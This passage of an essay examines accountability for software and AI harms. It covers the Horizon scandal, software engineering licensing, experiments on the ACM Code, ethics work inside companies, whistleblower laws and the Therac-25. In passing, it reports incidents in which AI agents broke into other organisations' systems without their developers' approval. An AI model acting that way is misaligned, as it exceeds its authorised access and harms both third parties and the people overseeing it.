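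The Post Office Horizon scandal tested these powers. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu and installed in British Post Office branches, involved no machine learning. It reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran the branches, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting.

A former Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence for the Post Office. *Horizon IT Scandal British Computer Society Role in Scandal Exposed* (2024), by the software audit firm Engprax, reports from a witness statement and a court transcript that he presented himself as a BCS member, a Chartered Engineer and a Chartered IT Professional. Engprax has campaigned against BCS over the scandal, so its account is not neutral, but it cites specific documents.

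In January 2024, Business Biscuit reported that BCS had pledged to take any appropriate action under its code once the legal cases had concluded. Engprax doubted that it could, because the witness no longer appeared on the register of Chartered Engineers and his membership seemed to have lapsed. In November 2024 he resigned his credentials after a warning that he could face disciplinary action. Engprax called this the only recorded case of someone losing professional status under threat of discipline for their part in the scandal.

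The case shows that a professional title can influence a court and that a society can put some pressure on the person who holds it. But the pressure came many years after the trials, and a resignation leaves no finding about whether the witness broke the code. A society that waits for the courts avoids contradicting them and is probably fairer to the accused, but its decision then comes too late to have much effect.

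In a comment published in HackerNoon's *How We Risk Learning the Wrong Lessons From the Horizon IT Scandal* (2024), BCS said it is "not a regulatory body". Junade Ali, who wrote the article and runs Engprax, objected that the British government lists Chartered Engineer in its register of regulated professions. Both have a point, because BCS helps decide who may use certain titles and a few activities are reserved for people who hold them, but most software work needs no title.

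### The Texas licence

American states license engineers who offer their services to the public, such as those who design bridges. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first state board to recognise software engineering as a field in which it would grant licences. No examination in the subject existed, so the board licensed early applicants based on long experience and references.

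In May 1999 the ACM's Council opposed licensing software engineers, which it considered premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The ACM was still working with the IEEE Computer Society, through their joint committee, to make software engineering a profession. It left the committee the following year because it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

It gave three main reasons. Software engineering had no settled body of knowledge on which to examine people, so a licence would falsely assure the public that its holder was competent. The licensing system had grown up around civil engineering and did not match how companies make software. Licensing would also shut out many of the best software engineers. Candidates on the ordinary route to a licence first took a general engineering examination, which covered subjects such as thermodynamics that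 few programmers had studied.

The IEEE Computer Society disagreed and continued its work. It published a guide to the field's body of knowledge in 2004, and the IEEE supported creating a national examination. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the tests that state boards use, first offered a software engineering examination in April 2013. In 2018 it announced that the April 2019 sitting would be the last. The United States had more than a million software developers, but the first five sittings had drawn 81 candidates in total.

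Few software engineers got the licence, mostly because they did not need it. Texas, like most states, exempts employees who work on their own company's products, as most software developers do. An engineer at the company that sold the loan model could have studied and paid for the examination and gained a title and some extra legal duties, but she could have done the same job without the licence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a compulsory licence would do, but better evidence that a voluntary one will attract almost nobody unless employers or customers ask for it.

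The ACM's warning about false assurance is harder to assess because so few people obtained the licence that the public had little chance to rely on it.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

The most developed recent proposal comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that regulators and courts have focused on the wrong target. She says the government is too slow and lacks expertise, companies put profit ahead of safety, and people who sue technology firms have rarely won. She would target the engineers instead, because their decisions determine whether a system is safe.

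Her main example is the rush to build medical AI in 2020. Within months, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its spread, some in four weeks or less. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the teams had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for use on real patients, though hospitals were already using some of them.

Sharma wants her licence for AI engineers to prevent this. Licensed engineers would collaborate on technical and ethical standards for each field of use and police one another. A basic error in a system that lives depend on would be malpractice, and she expects engineers facing that risk to either build such tools responsibly or refuse to build them.

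She restated the case in an interview published in October 2026, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without their developers' approval. She emphasised culture most, saying that a profession gives its members a loyalty to something other than their employer and allows an engineer to object that an order breaks professional standards without having to resign. An association run by the profession would set the standards, investigate complaints and discipline members, but would also protect them.

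Sharma's proposal does more to assign responsibility than any of the societies' codes. It holds a licensed engineer to written standards and puts her livelihood at risk if she doesn't meet them. But it would still need a rule about which engineer is responsible for which system, since several people worked on the loan model. Building law deals with a similar problem by requiring a licensed engineer to seal the drawings. A comparable rule for machine learning might require a licensed engineer to approve each new version. Under that rule, the bank could not have let a program put the March version into service by itself.

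BCS wants something similar for a narrower group. In its manifesto for the 2024 general election, it proposed that anyone with a significant role in IT should be professionally registered, which in practice would mean holding chartered status. Business Biscuit's *Strike off unethical tech bosses, professional body urges next government* quotes Alastair Revell, then president of BCS, as saying that even if BCS disciplined a member over Horizon, "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them." He wanted the government to make chartered status a licence to practise in key areas such as AI, and to require people to renew it regularly.

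BCS has cited the Horizon scandal throughout this campaign. It told FutureScot that licensing AI workers would make an "AI version" of the scandal less likely, and its *Learning from the Post Office Horizon IT scandal* described an event about registration at which Lee Castleton, a former postmaster, told his story. The scandal shows what happens when people trust a computer too readily, but it supports licensing people who build machine learning systems less clearly. The best-known failures at the Post Office happened after the software was in use, when managers and lawyers treated its figures as proof and prosecuted people on that basis. A licence for developers would not have covered those decisions. BCS also wants chief executives and directors who decide how to use AI to share in the accountability, which fits the facts of Horizon better.

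By September 2026, BCS had extended its work to the people who check AI systems as well as those who build them. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports a speech in Edinburgh by BCS deputy president Emma Logan. She compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, where societies created qualifications and oversight after learning what happens without them. BCS leads a government-backed consortium that is trying to lay the foundations of an AI assurance profession, whose members would test other people's systems and report on whether they are safe. It may be easier to begin with assurance than with development, because an independent assessor puts their name to a judgment by signing a report, whereas a model usually has dozens of contributors.

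In a YouGov poll for BCS, 85% of respondents wanted a public register and a code of conduct, and 82% wanted chartered status for people in high-impact AI roles. Half thought that an independent body such as BCS should be responsible for upholding standards in IT, and 46% thought that the government should be. BCS would gain members and influence from registration. Respondents supported these measures when asked about them, but the poll doesn't show how they would weigh them against higher prices or a shortage of staff.

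### Certificates

Personal certification is the mildest option now available. A certificate shows that its holder met certain criteria when assessed, but people without one can do the same work. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes a programme for individuals and organisations based on four criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The association markets it as a way to build trust and reduce risk.

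Four in five BCS members in a survey that Logan quoted wanted recognised ethics training or certification for AI. A certificate could have some force if customers required it. The bank could refuse to buy a loan model unless a certified person had assessed it, just as many companies buy only from suppliers whose processes an auditor has approved.

But a certificate gives the bank only some evidence of the assessor's training, and does not settle who is responsible if the March version causes harm. Buyers may also take it for more than it is, which is the fault the ACM saw in licensing. For example, the holder of a certificate in algorithmic bias may not have compared this bank's refusals by age.

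### Objections and replies

The ACM's objection from 2000, that there was no settled body of knowledge to base an exam on, applies more strongly to machine learning. The techniques change every few years, and developers often lack a full specification of what their systems should do. Experts disagree about the correct error rate for a loan model, so an examiner could not mark an answer about it.

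Sharma answers that engineers should work out standards separately for each field. The COVID-19 tools partly support her, because reviewers could identify their errors as basic. An examination could cover errors such as testing a diagnostic tool on the same patients whose records trained it, long before the profession agreed on anything harder. She also told Gosier that professionalisation is "not a quick fix", and that engineers first need ways to meet, share information and learn from one another. This is sensible, but if the community has to come before the licence, the licence will not help anyone harmed by a system in the next few years.

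A second group of critics worries about barriers to entry. Many good programmers are self-taught, and a licence that required a particular degree would exclude them. It would also raise the price of a skill that is already scarce. In Logan's survey, 35% of BCS members called AI the single biggest skills gap. Letting a profession police itself is a further problem because existing members benefit when few newcomers get in.

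BCS can reply that it wants registration only where the stakes are high. Its *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report* mentions automated decision-making and the handling of especially sensitive personal data. That would include the loan model but probably not a program that recommends films. This limit would reduce the cost considerably, but it is difficult to decide which general-purpose models would need registered staff. A company with no licensed staff might train a text generator for office correspondence, and a hospital might later use it to summarise patients' notes.

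Open-source development raises a similar difficulty. Sharma's licence would apply to people who build commercial products, so a volunteer who publishes a model for free would seemingly not need one, even if a company then built a product on it. The obvious remedy is to require a licence from whoever turns the free model into a product or puts it to a high-risk use, and to expect that person to test the whole system. That would place a heavy burden on someone who did not train the model and may not know what data went into it, though structural engineers also take responsibility for steel they did not make.

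Foreign developers are harder to regulate. When Gosier asked Sharma whether the government should slow down AI development, she replied that a slowdown in the United States would achieve little without an agreement among rival countries, since China produces models of comparable power. A national licence has the same problem, because a state cannot discipline an engineer abroad who never applied for one. It could still require a licensed person within its borders to approve a foreign system before anyone sells it there, much as with open-source models. This would protect the bank's customers reasonably well, but it would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer from another country.

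Probably the most important objection is that employers can dismiss engineers, and a duty to refuse is of little use to someone who will lose her job for refusing. In a HackerNoon article, Ali cites research he led in 2023, in which 75% of British software engineers had faced retaliation the last time they reported wrongdoing. The survey covered 280 engineers, and the percentage is presumably based on the smaller number who had reported something, so the true figure could be quite different, but even half that rate would be a serious problem.

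Sharma replies that a profession changes the bargain between engineer and employer. This works only if the licence is compulsory and covers people who work on their own company's products. The company that sells the loan model could then dismiss an engineer for refusing to approve the March version, but it would have to replace her with another licensed engineer, who would risk the same penalty by approving it. If the law had Texas's exemption, the company could give the job to someone without a licence.

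Ali doubts that rules would have this effect. He points out that the Horizon prosecutions went ahead even though the lawyers who brought them belonged to one of the most heavily regulated professions in Britain and the Post Office had a financial regulator. He thinks organisations avoid disasters when people can raise problems safely and managers investigate them. He accepts that some regulation may help, but he would start by strengthening the legal protection of whistleblowers.

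Horizon shows that licences do not prevent bad decisions, but they can still help establish who must answer afterwards. Lawyers at least have a regulator with the power to end their careers, whereas BCS could not have ended the career of anyone at Fujitsu. Licensing is also compatible with protecting whistleblowers. BCS has called for safe whistleblowing channels alongside licensing, and an engineer who refuses to approve a system would need legal protection from dismissal whether or not she had a licence.

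## Whether codes change what developers and companies do

Professional societies rarely punish anyone for breaking a computing code, and most developers do not belong to a society that could. If the codes have much effect, it is probably because people read them and choose to behave differently. A few researchers have tested this by showing a code to some people and not to others. Many more have interviewed people who try to apply ethical principles at technology companies.

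### An experiment with the ACM Code

The ACM describes its Code as a basis for ethical decision-making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it serves that purpose, and believed they were the first to do so.

The participants were 63 undergraduates on a third-year software engineering course, who received extra credit, and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, whom a research firm recruited for $4,000. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest, the control group, that the backbone was strong ethical standards.

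Everyone then read the same 11 vignettes, short stories about a decision at work, in random order. For each one, participants chose which of two actions they would take or answered that they were unsure. In one vignette, a developer could download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. It resembled a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, in which an engineer took Waymo's code home and later joined Uber.

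Most of the vignettes came from real dilemmas. The researchers sorted 82 posts about ethics on Stack Exchange, a site where programmers ask each other for advice, into six groups, such as honesty to customers and the responsibility to report a problem. They wrote 15 vignettes from these and adapted six more from an earlier experiment on business students. Nine graduate students tried all 21, and the researchers preferred the vignettes the students disagreed about, because they reasoned that people don't need a code to make easy choices.

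The researchers compared the groups' answers to each of the eleven vignettes using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether one group's answers rank higher than chance would explain. Because running eleven tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance, they also used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many.

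The researchers found no significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. They tracked the students' use of the web page, and the result held when they excluded the two students who had neither opened the full Code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page. They did not track the professionals, for privacy reasons.

The counts below are for the professionals. Option A was the more questionable choice in some vignettes, so a higher count is not necessarily better.

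| Vignette | Chose A, shown the Code (49 people) | Chose A, control group (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to report | 35 (71%) | 33 (59%) |
| Intellectual property | 35 (71%) | 28 (50%) |
| User data collection | 15 (31%) | 22 (39%) |
| Honesty to customer | 25 (51%) | 27 (48%) |
| Taking data home (like Waymo) | 5 (10%) | 6 (11%) |
| Evading a test (like Volkswagen) | 21 (43%) | 21 (38%) |

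The biggest gap was on intellectual property. Before correction, its p-value was roughly 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about once in fifty tries if the Code made no difference. Most researchers would call that significant if they had run only one test. With eleven tests, a single low p-value has to be below about 0.005 to remain significant after correction.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

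A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. In the vignette on the responsibility to report, the professionals shown the Code chose option A 12.5 percentage points more often than the control group. Given the size of the groups, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points lower than the control group to about 31 points higher.

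Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for if it exists. For a comparison of two percentages, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that choose option A, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With shares of 0.714 and 0.589, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.446 ÷ 0.0156, or about 225 people per group. McNamara and colleagues had groups of 49 and 56. If the Code did change the answers of one developer in eight, they had only about a 27% chance of detecting it, and the correction for eleven tests reduced that chance further.

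The difference is not statistically significant even with the students included. The students also chose option A more often after seeing the Code (23 of 29) than without it (23 of 34). In the combined samples, the shares are 74% with the Code and 62% without it (p ≈ 0.09). Singling out this vignette as the one where the Code worked would also be a mistake, because some of the eleven vignettes will show a gap by chance.

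The design probably made any effect harder to find. The control group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the Code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. Before the study, 63 of the 168 participants already knew that the ACM had a code, and some of them were presumably in the control group. Almost all participants (159) thought that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important to an organisation's success.

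The choices were also hypothetical. Participants answered as lead developers at an imaginary company, with no real deadline or manager, so they may have found it easier to give a good answer than they would at work. But a code might be most useful to someone who already knows the right thing to do and needs an argument to put to a manager, and a questionnaire cannot measure that benefit. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, that real situations rarely offer only two options, and that a larger sample might have given a significant result.

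The experiment is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect. If reading the Code had turned most careless developers into careful ones, even this study would probably have detected the change. It is much weaker evidence about a modest effect. The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, goes further than the data support, although Murphy-Hill says in the text only that the team was unable to find an effect.

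### Students who remembered Volkswagen

The experiment did find one difference, on a vignette based on Volkswagen. The company had programmed some diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and keep pollution within the limits only during the test. In the vignette, a developer could agree or refuse to write software that evades a test.

After the questionnaire, participants could mention any news stories they had recognised. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the software. The counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had agreed (p = 0.013 for the difference).

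McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about well-known scandals might influence them more than a code does. A story about a prosecution gives a developer a vivid reason to refuse similar work. But the students who remembered the Volkswagen scandal were not a random group. Students who follow news about their profession may also care more about its ethics, and refusing to write the software might have brought the scandal to mind. A better test would tell a random half of the participants about Volkswagen before they decide.

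Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 agreed to write the test-evading software. The share who agreed was slightly higher among those who had seen the Code. These are only questionnaire answers, but the figure is worrying because each professional had at least five years' experience.

### What other studies of codes have found

In *The effect of codes of ethics and personal denial of responsibility*, Harrington (1996) asked information systems staff about computer abuse. She compared general company codes with codes written specifically for computing, and measured how strongly each person tended to deny responsibility.

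General company codes made no difference to the staff as a whole, but they did affect those who tended to deny responsibility. Harrington suggests that a code may make it clearer who is responsible and leave such people fewer excuses. Codes specific to computing directly affected judgments and intentions about sabotage. But the codes mattered much less than the tendency to deny responsibility, which was related to every kind of abuse she studied.

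Peterson (2002), in *Computer ethics*, found a similar pattern among business professionals. Clear company guidelines on using computers were associated with better intentions only among people who did not believe strongly in universal moral rules. The others had good intentions with or without guidelines. Both studies suggest that codes help people with weaker principles most. *Good apples in good barrels*, however, reports that conscientious people respond more to the enforcement of a code. Clear rules may help people who would otherwise make excuses, while conscientious people may notice more readily whether the organisation takes its rules seriously.

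These are single studies, but meta-analyses have statistically pooled the results of many studies of business codes. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) drew on more than 30 years of research into how a person's character, the nature of the issue and the organisation's environment influence unethical decisions at work. It found that merely having a code had no detectable effect, whereas enforcing one did. *Good apples in good barrels* notes that the conclusion about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies.

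Schell-Busey's doctoral dissertation, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), was more favourable to codes. She pooled 36 studies, almost nine in ten of them from the United States, and converted each result to a common scale. On this scale, 0 means people with and without a code behaved the same, and 0.2 means they differed by a fifth of a standard deviation.

| What the studies measured | Number of results | Average effect of having a code | 95% confidence interval |
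|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' ethical judgments | 11 | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.37 |
| Individuals' intentions | 5 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.55 |
| Individuals' behaviour | 8 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Companies' behaviour | 10 | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.31 |

All four averages are positive but small. An effect of 0.2 would mean that a typical person with a code behaved better than about 58% of people without one, compared with 50% if codes made no difference.

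Nearly three-quarters of the underlying studies did not assign people at random. They compared employees who said their company had a code with employees who said it did not. Companies with codes are often larger, and may also have better managers and stricter auditors, so effects attributed to the code may come from the managers and auditors instead. Most studies also relied on people's own reports of how ethically they behaved.

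The few studies that assigned people at random are hard to interpret. In the three that measured ethical judgments, the average effect was 0.49, compared with 0.08 in the studies without random assignment. In the three that measured actual behaviour, it was 0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who have just read a code may know better what answer to give without behaving much differently, but three studies are too few to establish this.

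Schell-Busey also tried to measure support for the code. In studies that asked only whether a company enforced its code, the effect was positive but not significant. In studies that asked employees to rate how strongly the company enforced it, stronger enforcement was correlated with better company behaviour (0.14, from two results). Support from top managers was also correlated with better behaviour (0.23, from five results). These correlations do not show that enforcement caused the better behaviour.

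The two meta-analyses differ on whether a code has any effect by itself, but in practice an effect of 0.2 is not much different from no detectable effect. McNamara and colleagues' result is consistent with either finding. An experiment would need roughly 200 people per group to detect an average effect on intentions as small as Schell-Busey's 0.28, and theirs had 78 people who saw the Code and 90 who did not, even with students and professionals combined.

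Both analyses suggest that a code is more likely to change behavior when managers support and enforce it than when it exists only as text. This is a problem for codes written by professional societies. The ACM can discipline its members but does not run their workplaces. Employers decide whether to build the ACM Code into their reviews, promotions and budgets, and most have no obligation to do so.

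### Ethics staff at technology companies

Many technology companies have written their own AI principles and hired people to apply them. These principles ought to work better than a professional society's code, because a company can enforce them on its employees if it wants to.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and attended industry workshops and training programmes. They describe a "decoupling" of policy, practice and outcome, in which a company announces principles but its daily work continues much as before.

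Product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff and said they would be happy to help, but launches came first. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president wanted to get in the way of someone else's launch. Ethics staff could usually recommend changes but not require them, and the product managers who controlled the time and money had deadlines to meet. Teams often asked for a review only after training a model, when changes were expensive.

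Companies also rewarded teams for performance on measures such as revenue and monthly users, which an ethical improvement might not raise. One intern worked on whether his company should slow the spread of harmful material on its platform. His team had to show that doing nothing would cost more money than acting, and he never saw evidence that strong during his internship.

When ethics staff recommended tools for checking how a model treated different groups, engineers asked for a target. One participant recalled the question as "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often nobody had an answer. The ACM Code does not define "major risk", so it also gives no threshold for judging the loan-scoring model that began refusing more young applicants.

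Ethics staff without formal authority had to rely on personal relationships, which a reorganisation could destroy overnight. One intern had three bosses in three months. Unless a company attaches a duty to a post rather than to a particular employee, a reorganisation may leave nobody responsible for it.

Some staff got further by avoiding the word "ethics" and offering to help a team make a better product. This works when the ethical problem is also a quality problem. It would be less persuasive in the loan case, where a product manager could point to the overall error rate and say the product was as good as before.

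Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common these obstacles are. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Frustrated people may have been more willing to talk, though such agreements may have silenced those with the most serious complaints. The researchers also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team and saw no need to, because each product team had its own standards. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms.

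Some supporting evidence comes from a survey, cited by Ali and colleagues, in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the client did not carry out.

### Checklists and other people's responsibility

Turning a principle into a checklist can make it harder to ignore. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. The practitioners thought a checklist could give some structure to work that people had been improvising and strengthen the position of someone who wanted to raise a concern. They also worried that teams would tick the boxes without thinking.

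A checklist could have helped with the loan model if it had required comparing refusals by age before each new version went live. The study did not measure whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems. A checklist also needs someone with the authority to stop a launch when an item fails.

A code assumes that developers see its items as their job. David Widder and Dawn Nafus questioned this in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), for which they interviewed 27 AI engineers. Developers usually assemble AI systems from components that other people made, then pass the result on to someone else. Many of the engineers thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were for whoever came before or after them in the chain to answer.

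This resembles the denial of responsibility that Harrington measured, but she treated it as a trait that some people have more than others, while Widder and Nafus trace it to how companies divide work. Even an honest, conscientious engineer might come to the same view. A developer of a general-purpose component often cannot know who will use it or for what. If a bank buys the finished loan model, the supplier's engineer may assume that the bank checks the refusals, while the bank's analyst assumes that the supplier tested for them. A code addressed to "a computing professional" does little to correct either assumption.

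### Changes in company practice since 2019

Much of this evidence dates from before companies had large responsible AI programmes. A more recent review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 empirical studies of people in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025.

Studies of developers show a clear change around 2023. In the earlier studies, many developers had never considered fairness relevant to their work, and those who tested for it did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Later studies describe specialised jobs, regular testing procedures and more consistent documentation. Some companies even include the quality of documentation in employees' performance targets, which addresses one of the complaints Ali and colleagues heard. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and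 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

Professional codes do not seem to have done much to raise awareness. The review lists only regulation, company policy, cultural norms and demographic factors as influences on it. European developers often first encountered these ideas through data protection law. Privacy ranked as the top concern in all four studies that compared priorities, probably because the law already required companies to protect it.

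Regulation did not guarantee good practice either. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided expert staff or systematic support for it. Studies of documentation also found that companies were sometimes unclear about who was responsible for it.

The improvement may partly be a change in how people talk about responsible AI. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. Employees who have attended several presentations on responsible AI will probably describe it more fluently, whether or not their company's models have changed. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them good access to the industry but also some interest in how its progress looks. However, they report that training, support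 and product-specific guidance remain inadequate.

### Volkswagen's engineers

Volkswagen's experience shows that recognising a problem can be easier than acting on it. McNamara and colleagues cite estimates that the emissions scandal had cost the company $30 billion by 2017, and that the excess pollution had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States.

According to the statement of facts that accompanied Volkswagen's guilty plea in the United States in 2017, some engineers objected to the scheme in 2006 with the support of their supervisors. A more senior manager decided to go ahead and told those present not to get caught. The engineers did not take their concerns to the authorities, and regulators did not expose the scheme until 2015.

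These engineers could see without a code that something was wrong. The passage on whistleblowing in the present ACM Code might have helped them with the next step, but the 1992 version was in force at the time, and it bound only ACM members. A German car engineer could easily have had no connection with the ACM.

Courts later convicted some of the individuals. In 2017 an American judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software, to 40 months in prison. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud, and sent two of them to prison. Following the company's plan did not protect Liang. But these convictions depended on a fraud that investigators could trace through meetings and documents. In the loan case, nobody decided to refuse more young applicants, so investigators would have no similar decision to find.

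### Protection for people who speak up

An engineer who reports a problem outside the company risks losing her job. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous employer, left because he expected to be the one who discovered any serious problem close to a launch and would then have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Several participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

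Mittelstadt objects to relying on such people at all, because he thinks it unacceptable for the public's vital interests to depend on developers' personal convictions or a company's fear of bad publicity. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sees more potential in whistleblowers, because companies use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from examining their algorithms and employees can often see what regulators cannot. She proposes stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, along with codes of conduct and published assessments of a system's likely effects on people. Her position seems reasonable as long as whistleblowing supplements regulation, since a regulator that never inspected anything would still depend on employees willing to take the risk of speaking up.

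The protection available now depends heavily on what the engineer reports:

| Law | Reports it protects |
|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act, reported by safety staff at developers of the most powerful models |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Act (2010) | Suspected breaches of consumer finance law, reported by staff of finance companies and their service providers |
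| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Matters of public interest such as crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety |
| EU AI Act, through the EU's whistleblower directive | Breaches of the AI Act |

The Californian law deals most directly with AI, but it would not help an engineer who worked on the loan model. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and her employer does not build models that pose such risks. The American consumer finance law might help her if she reasonably believed that the March refusals were illegal. In Britain she would also have to show that she reasonably believed the bank was breaching a legal duty, since a refused loan is not normally a danger to health or safety.

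The ACM Code is broader than any of these laws. It requires computing professionals to report signs of risk that might result in harm, even if the harm is legal. A developer who reports a model that treats young borrowers badly but lawfully has followed the Code, but her employer may still be free to dismiss her for it.

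## Who makes which decision in a machine learning system

Most harm that software causes comes from smaller decisions by people who may never have met, rather than from a meeting like Volkswagen's. An injured person has to find the decision that led to the harm before she can say who should answer for it. In the 1990s, researchers explained why this is difficult, using a case that involved no machine learning.

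### The Therac-25 and Nissenbaum's four barriers

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Three of the patients died.

In one accident, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The software registered only part of the correction. The beam came on at the strength meant for X-rays, without the metal parts that are normally in its path. The screen showed an error number, and the operator, who was used to harmless faults, chose to proceed.

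An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error, but the error had hurt nobody because that machine had hardware interlocks, which physically stop the beam when the settings do not match. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left the interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 accidents in *Computing and Accountability* (1994, expanded 1996) to show how computers make it harder to hold anyone to account. She adopts the view that a person is to blame for a harm if her action helped to cause it and was faulty, meaning intentional, reckless or careless. The operators who pressed the keys were the most directly involved in the injuries but had mostly not been careless. The fault lay mainly with engineers who tested too little, analysts who overestimated the machine's reliability, and a company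 that responded slowly to reports of trouble. Some hospitals were careless too. At one, the equipment for watching patients during treatment was not working.

Nissenbaum called this barrier to accountability "many hands". She described three others:

- **Bugs.** People talk about programming errors as a natural hazard, so a careless error looks like bad luck.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** When a computer takes over a job from a responsible person, people blame the computer and stop looking for anyone else.
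- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim full property rights in their software while their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Writers disagree about the first barrier. Gotterbarn, who later led the revision of the ACM Code, complained in *Informatics and Professional Responsibility* (2001) that engineers list everyone who failed and then treat the length of the list as an excuse for each of them. He thought that several people could be responsible for the same harm to different degrees, and he criticised Leveson for concluding that nobody could assign responsibility for the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner, however, were trying to prevent the next accident, and they warned that blaming one software error would leave the deeper causes in place. The two positions are compatible, because an investigator can reject a single-cause explanation and still hold several people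 responsible.

### What machine learning changes

Nissenbaum, with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, later revised each barrier for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They found that more people are involved than before, because developers now borrow whole trained models as well as code, and each model is itself the work of many people. They still consider tracing a harm through this chain a technical problem that engineers can solve.

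Bugs are the barrier to accountability that has changed the most. A programmer in the 1990s who called an error unavoidable was often making an excuse, but some error in a machine learning system is unavoidable. Developers distrust a model that scores 100% in testing, since it has probably memorised its examples. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can avoid answering for missed tumours whether or not it reaches 94% in use. If it does, they can say that every missed tumour was within the expected error, and if it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug.

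They reply that an error rate results from human decisions, and the same reply applies when someone blames errors on chance. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order in which the program processes the examples, and a different order can produce a model that misses different tumours. But developers can train several versions and compare them, and someone decides whether that is worth the cost.

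It is also easier to shift blame to computers when people think of them as agents. In interviews by Friedman and Millett (1995), 83% of 29 computer science students attributed decisions or intentions to computers, and 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample was small, all male and from one period, but the students knew how to program. Blaming the computer does not help the person it harmed. A rejected applicant, for example, cannot challenge a computer directly and may not know whom to petition instead (Blog of the APA, 2023).

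The trade secrecy that keeps auditors out of companies' systems can also keep defendants out. According to Katyal, American courts too often deny defendants access to the source code of programs that produced the evidence against them. Manufacturers have also shifted blame to users. Cooper and colleagues give the example of accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, where the claim that a driver misused the system can draw attention away from a misleading design.

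They recommend auditing each stage of development rather than only the finished product. Like Nissenbaum before them, they also favour strict liability, under which those best placed to prevent harm must pay for it without proof of fault. Victims would then be compensated even when too many people were involved to work out who was responsible. Stage-by-stage audits would help to work that out, and a failure in hundreds of American hospitals shows what such audits might find.

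### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors can save more patients if they treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

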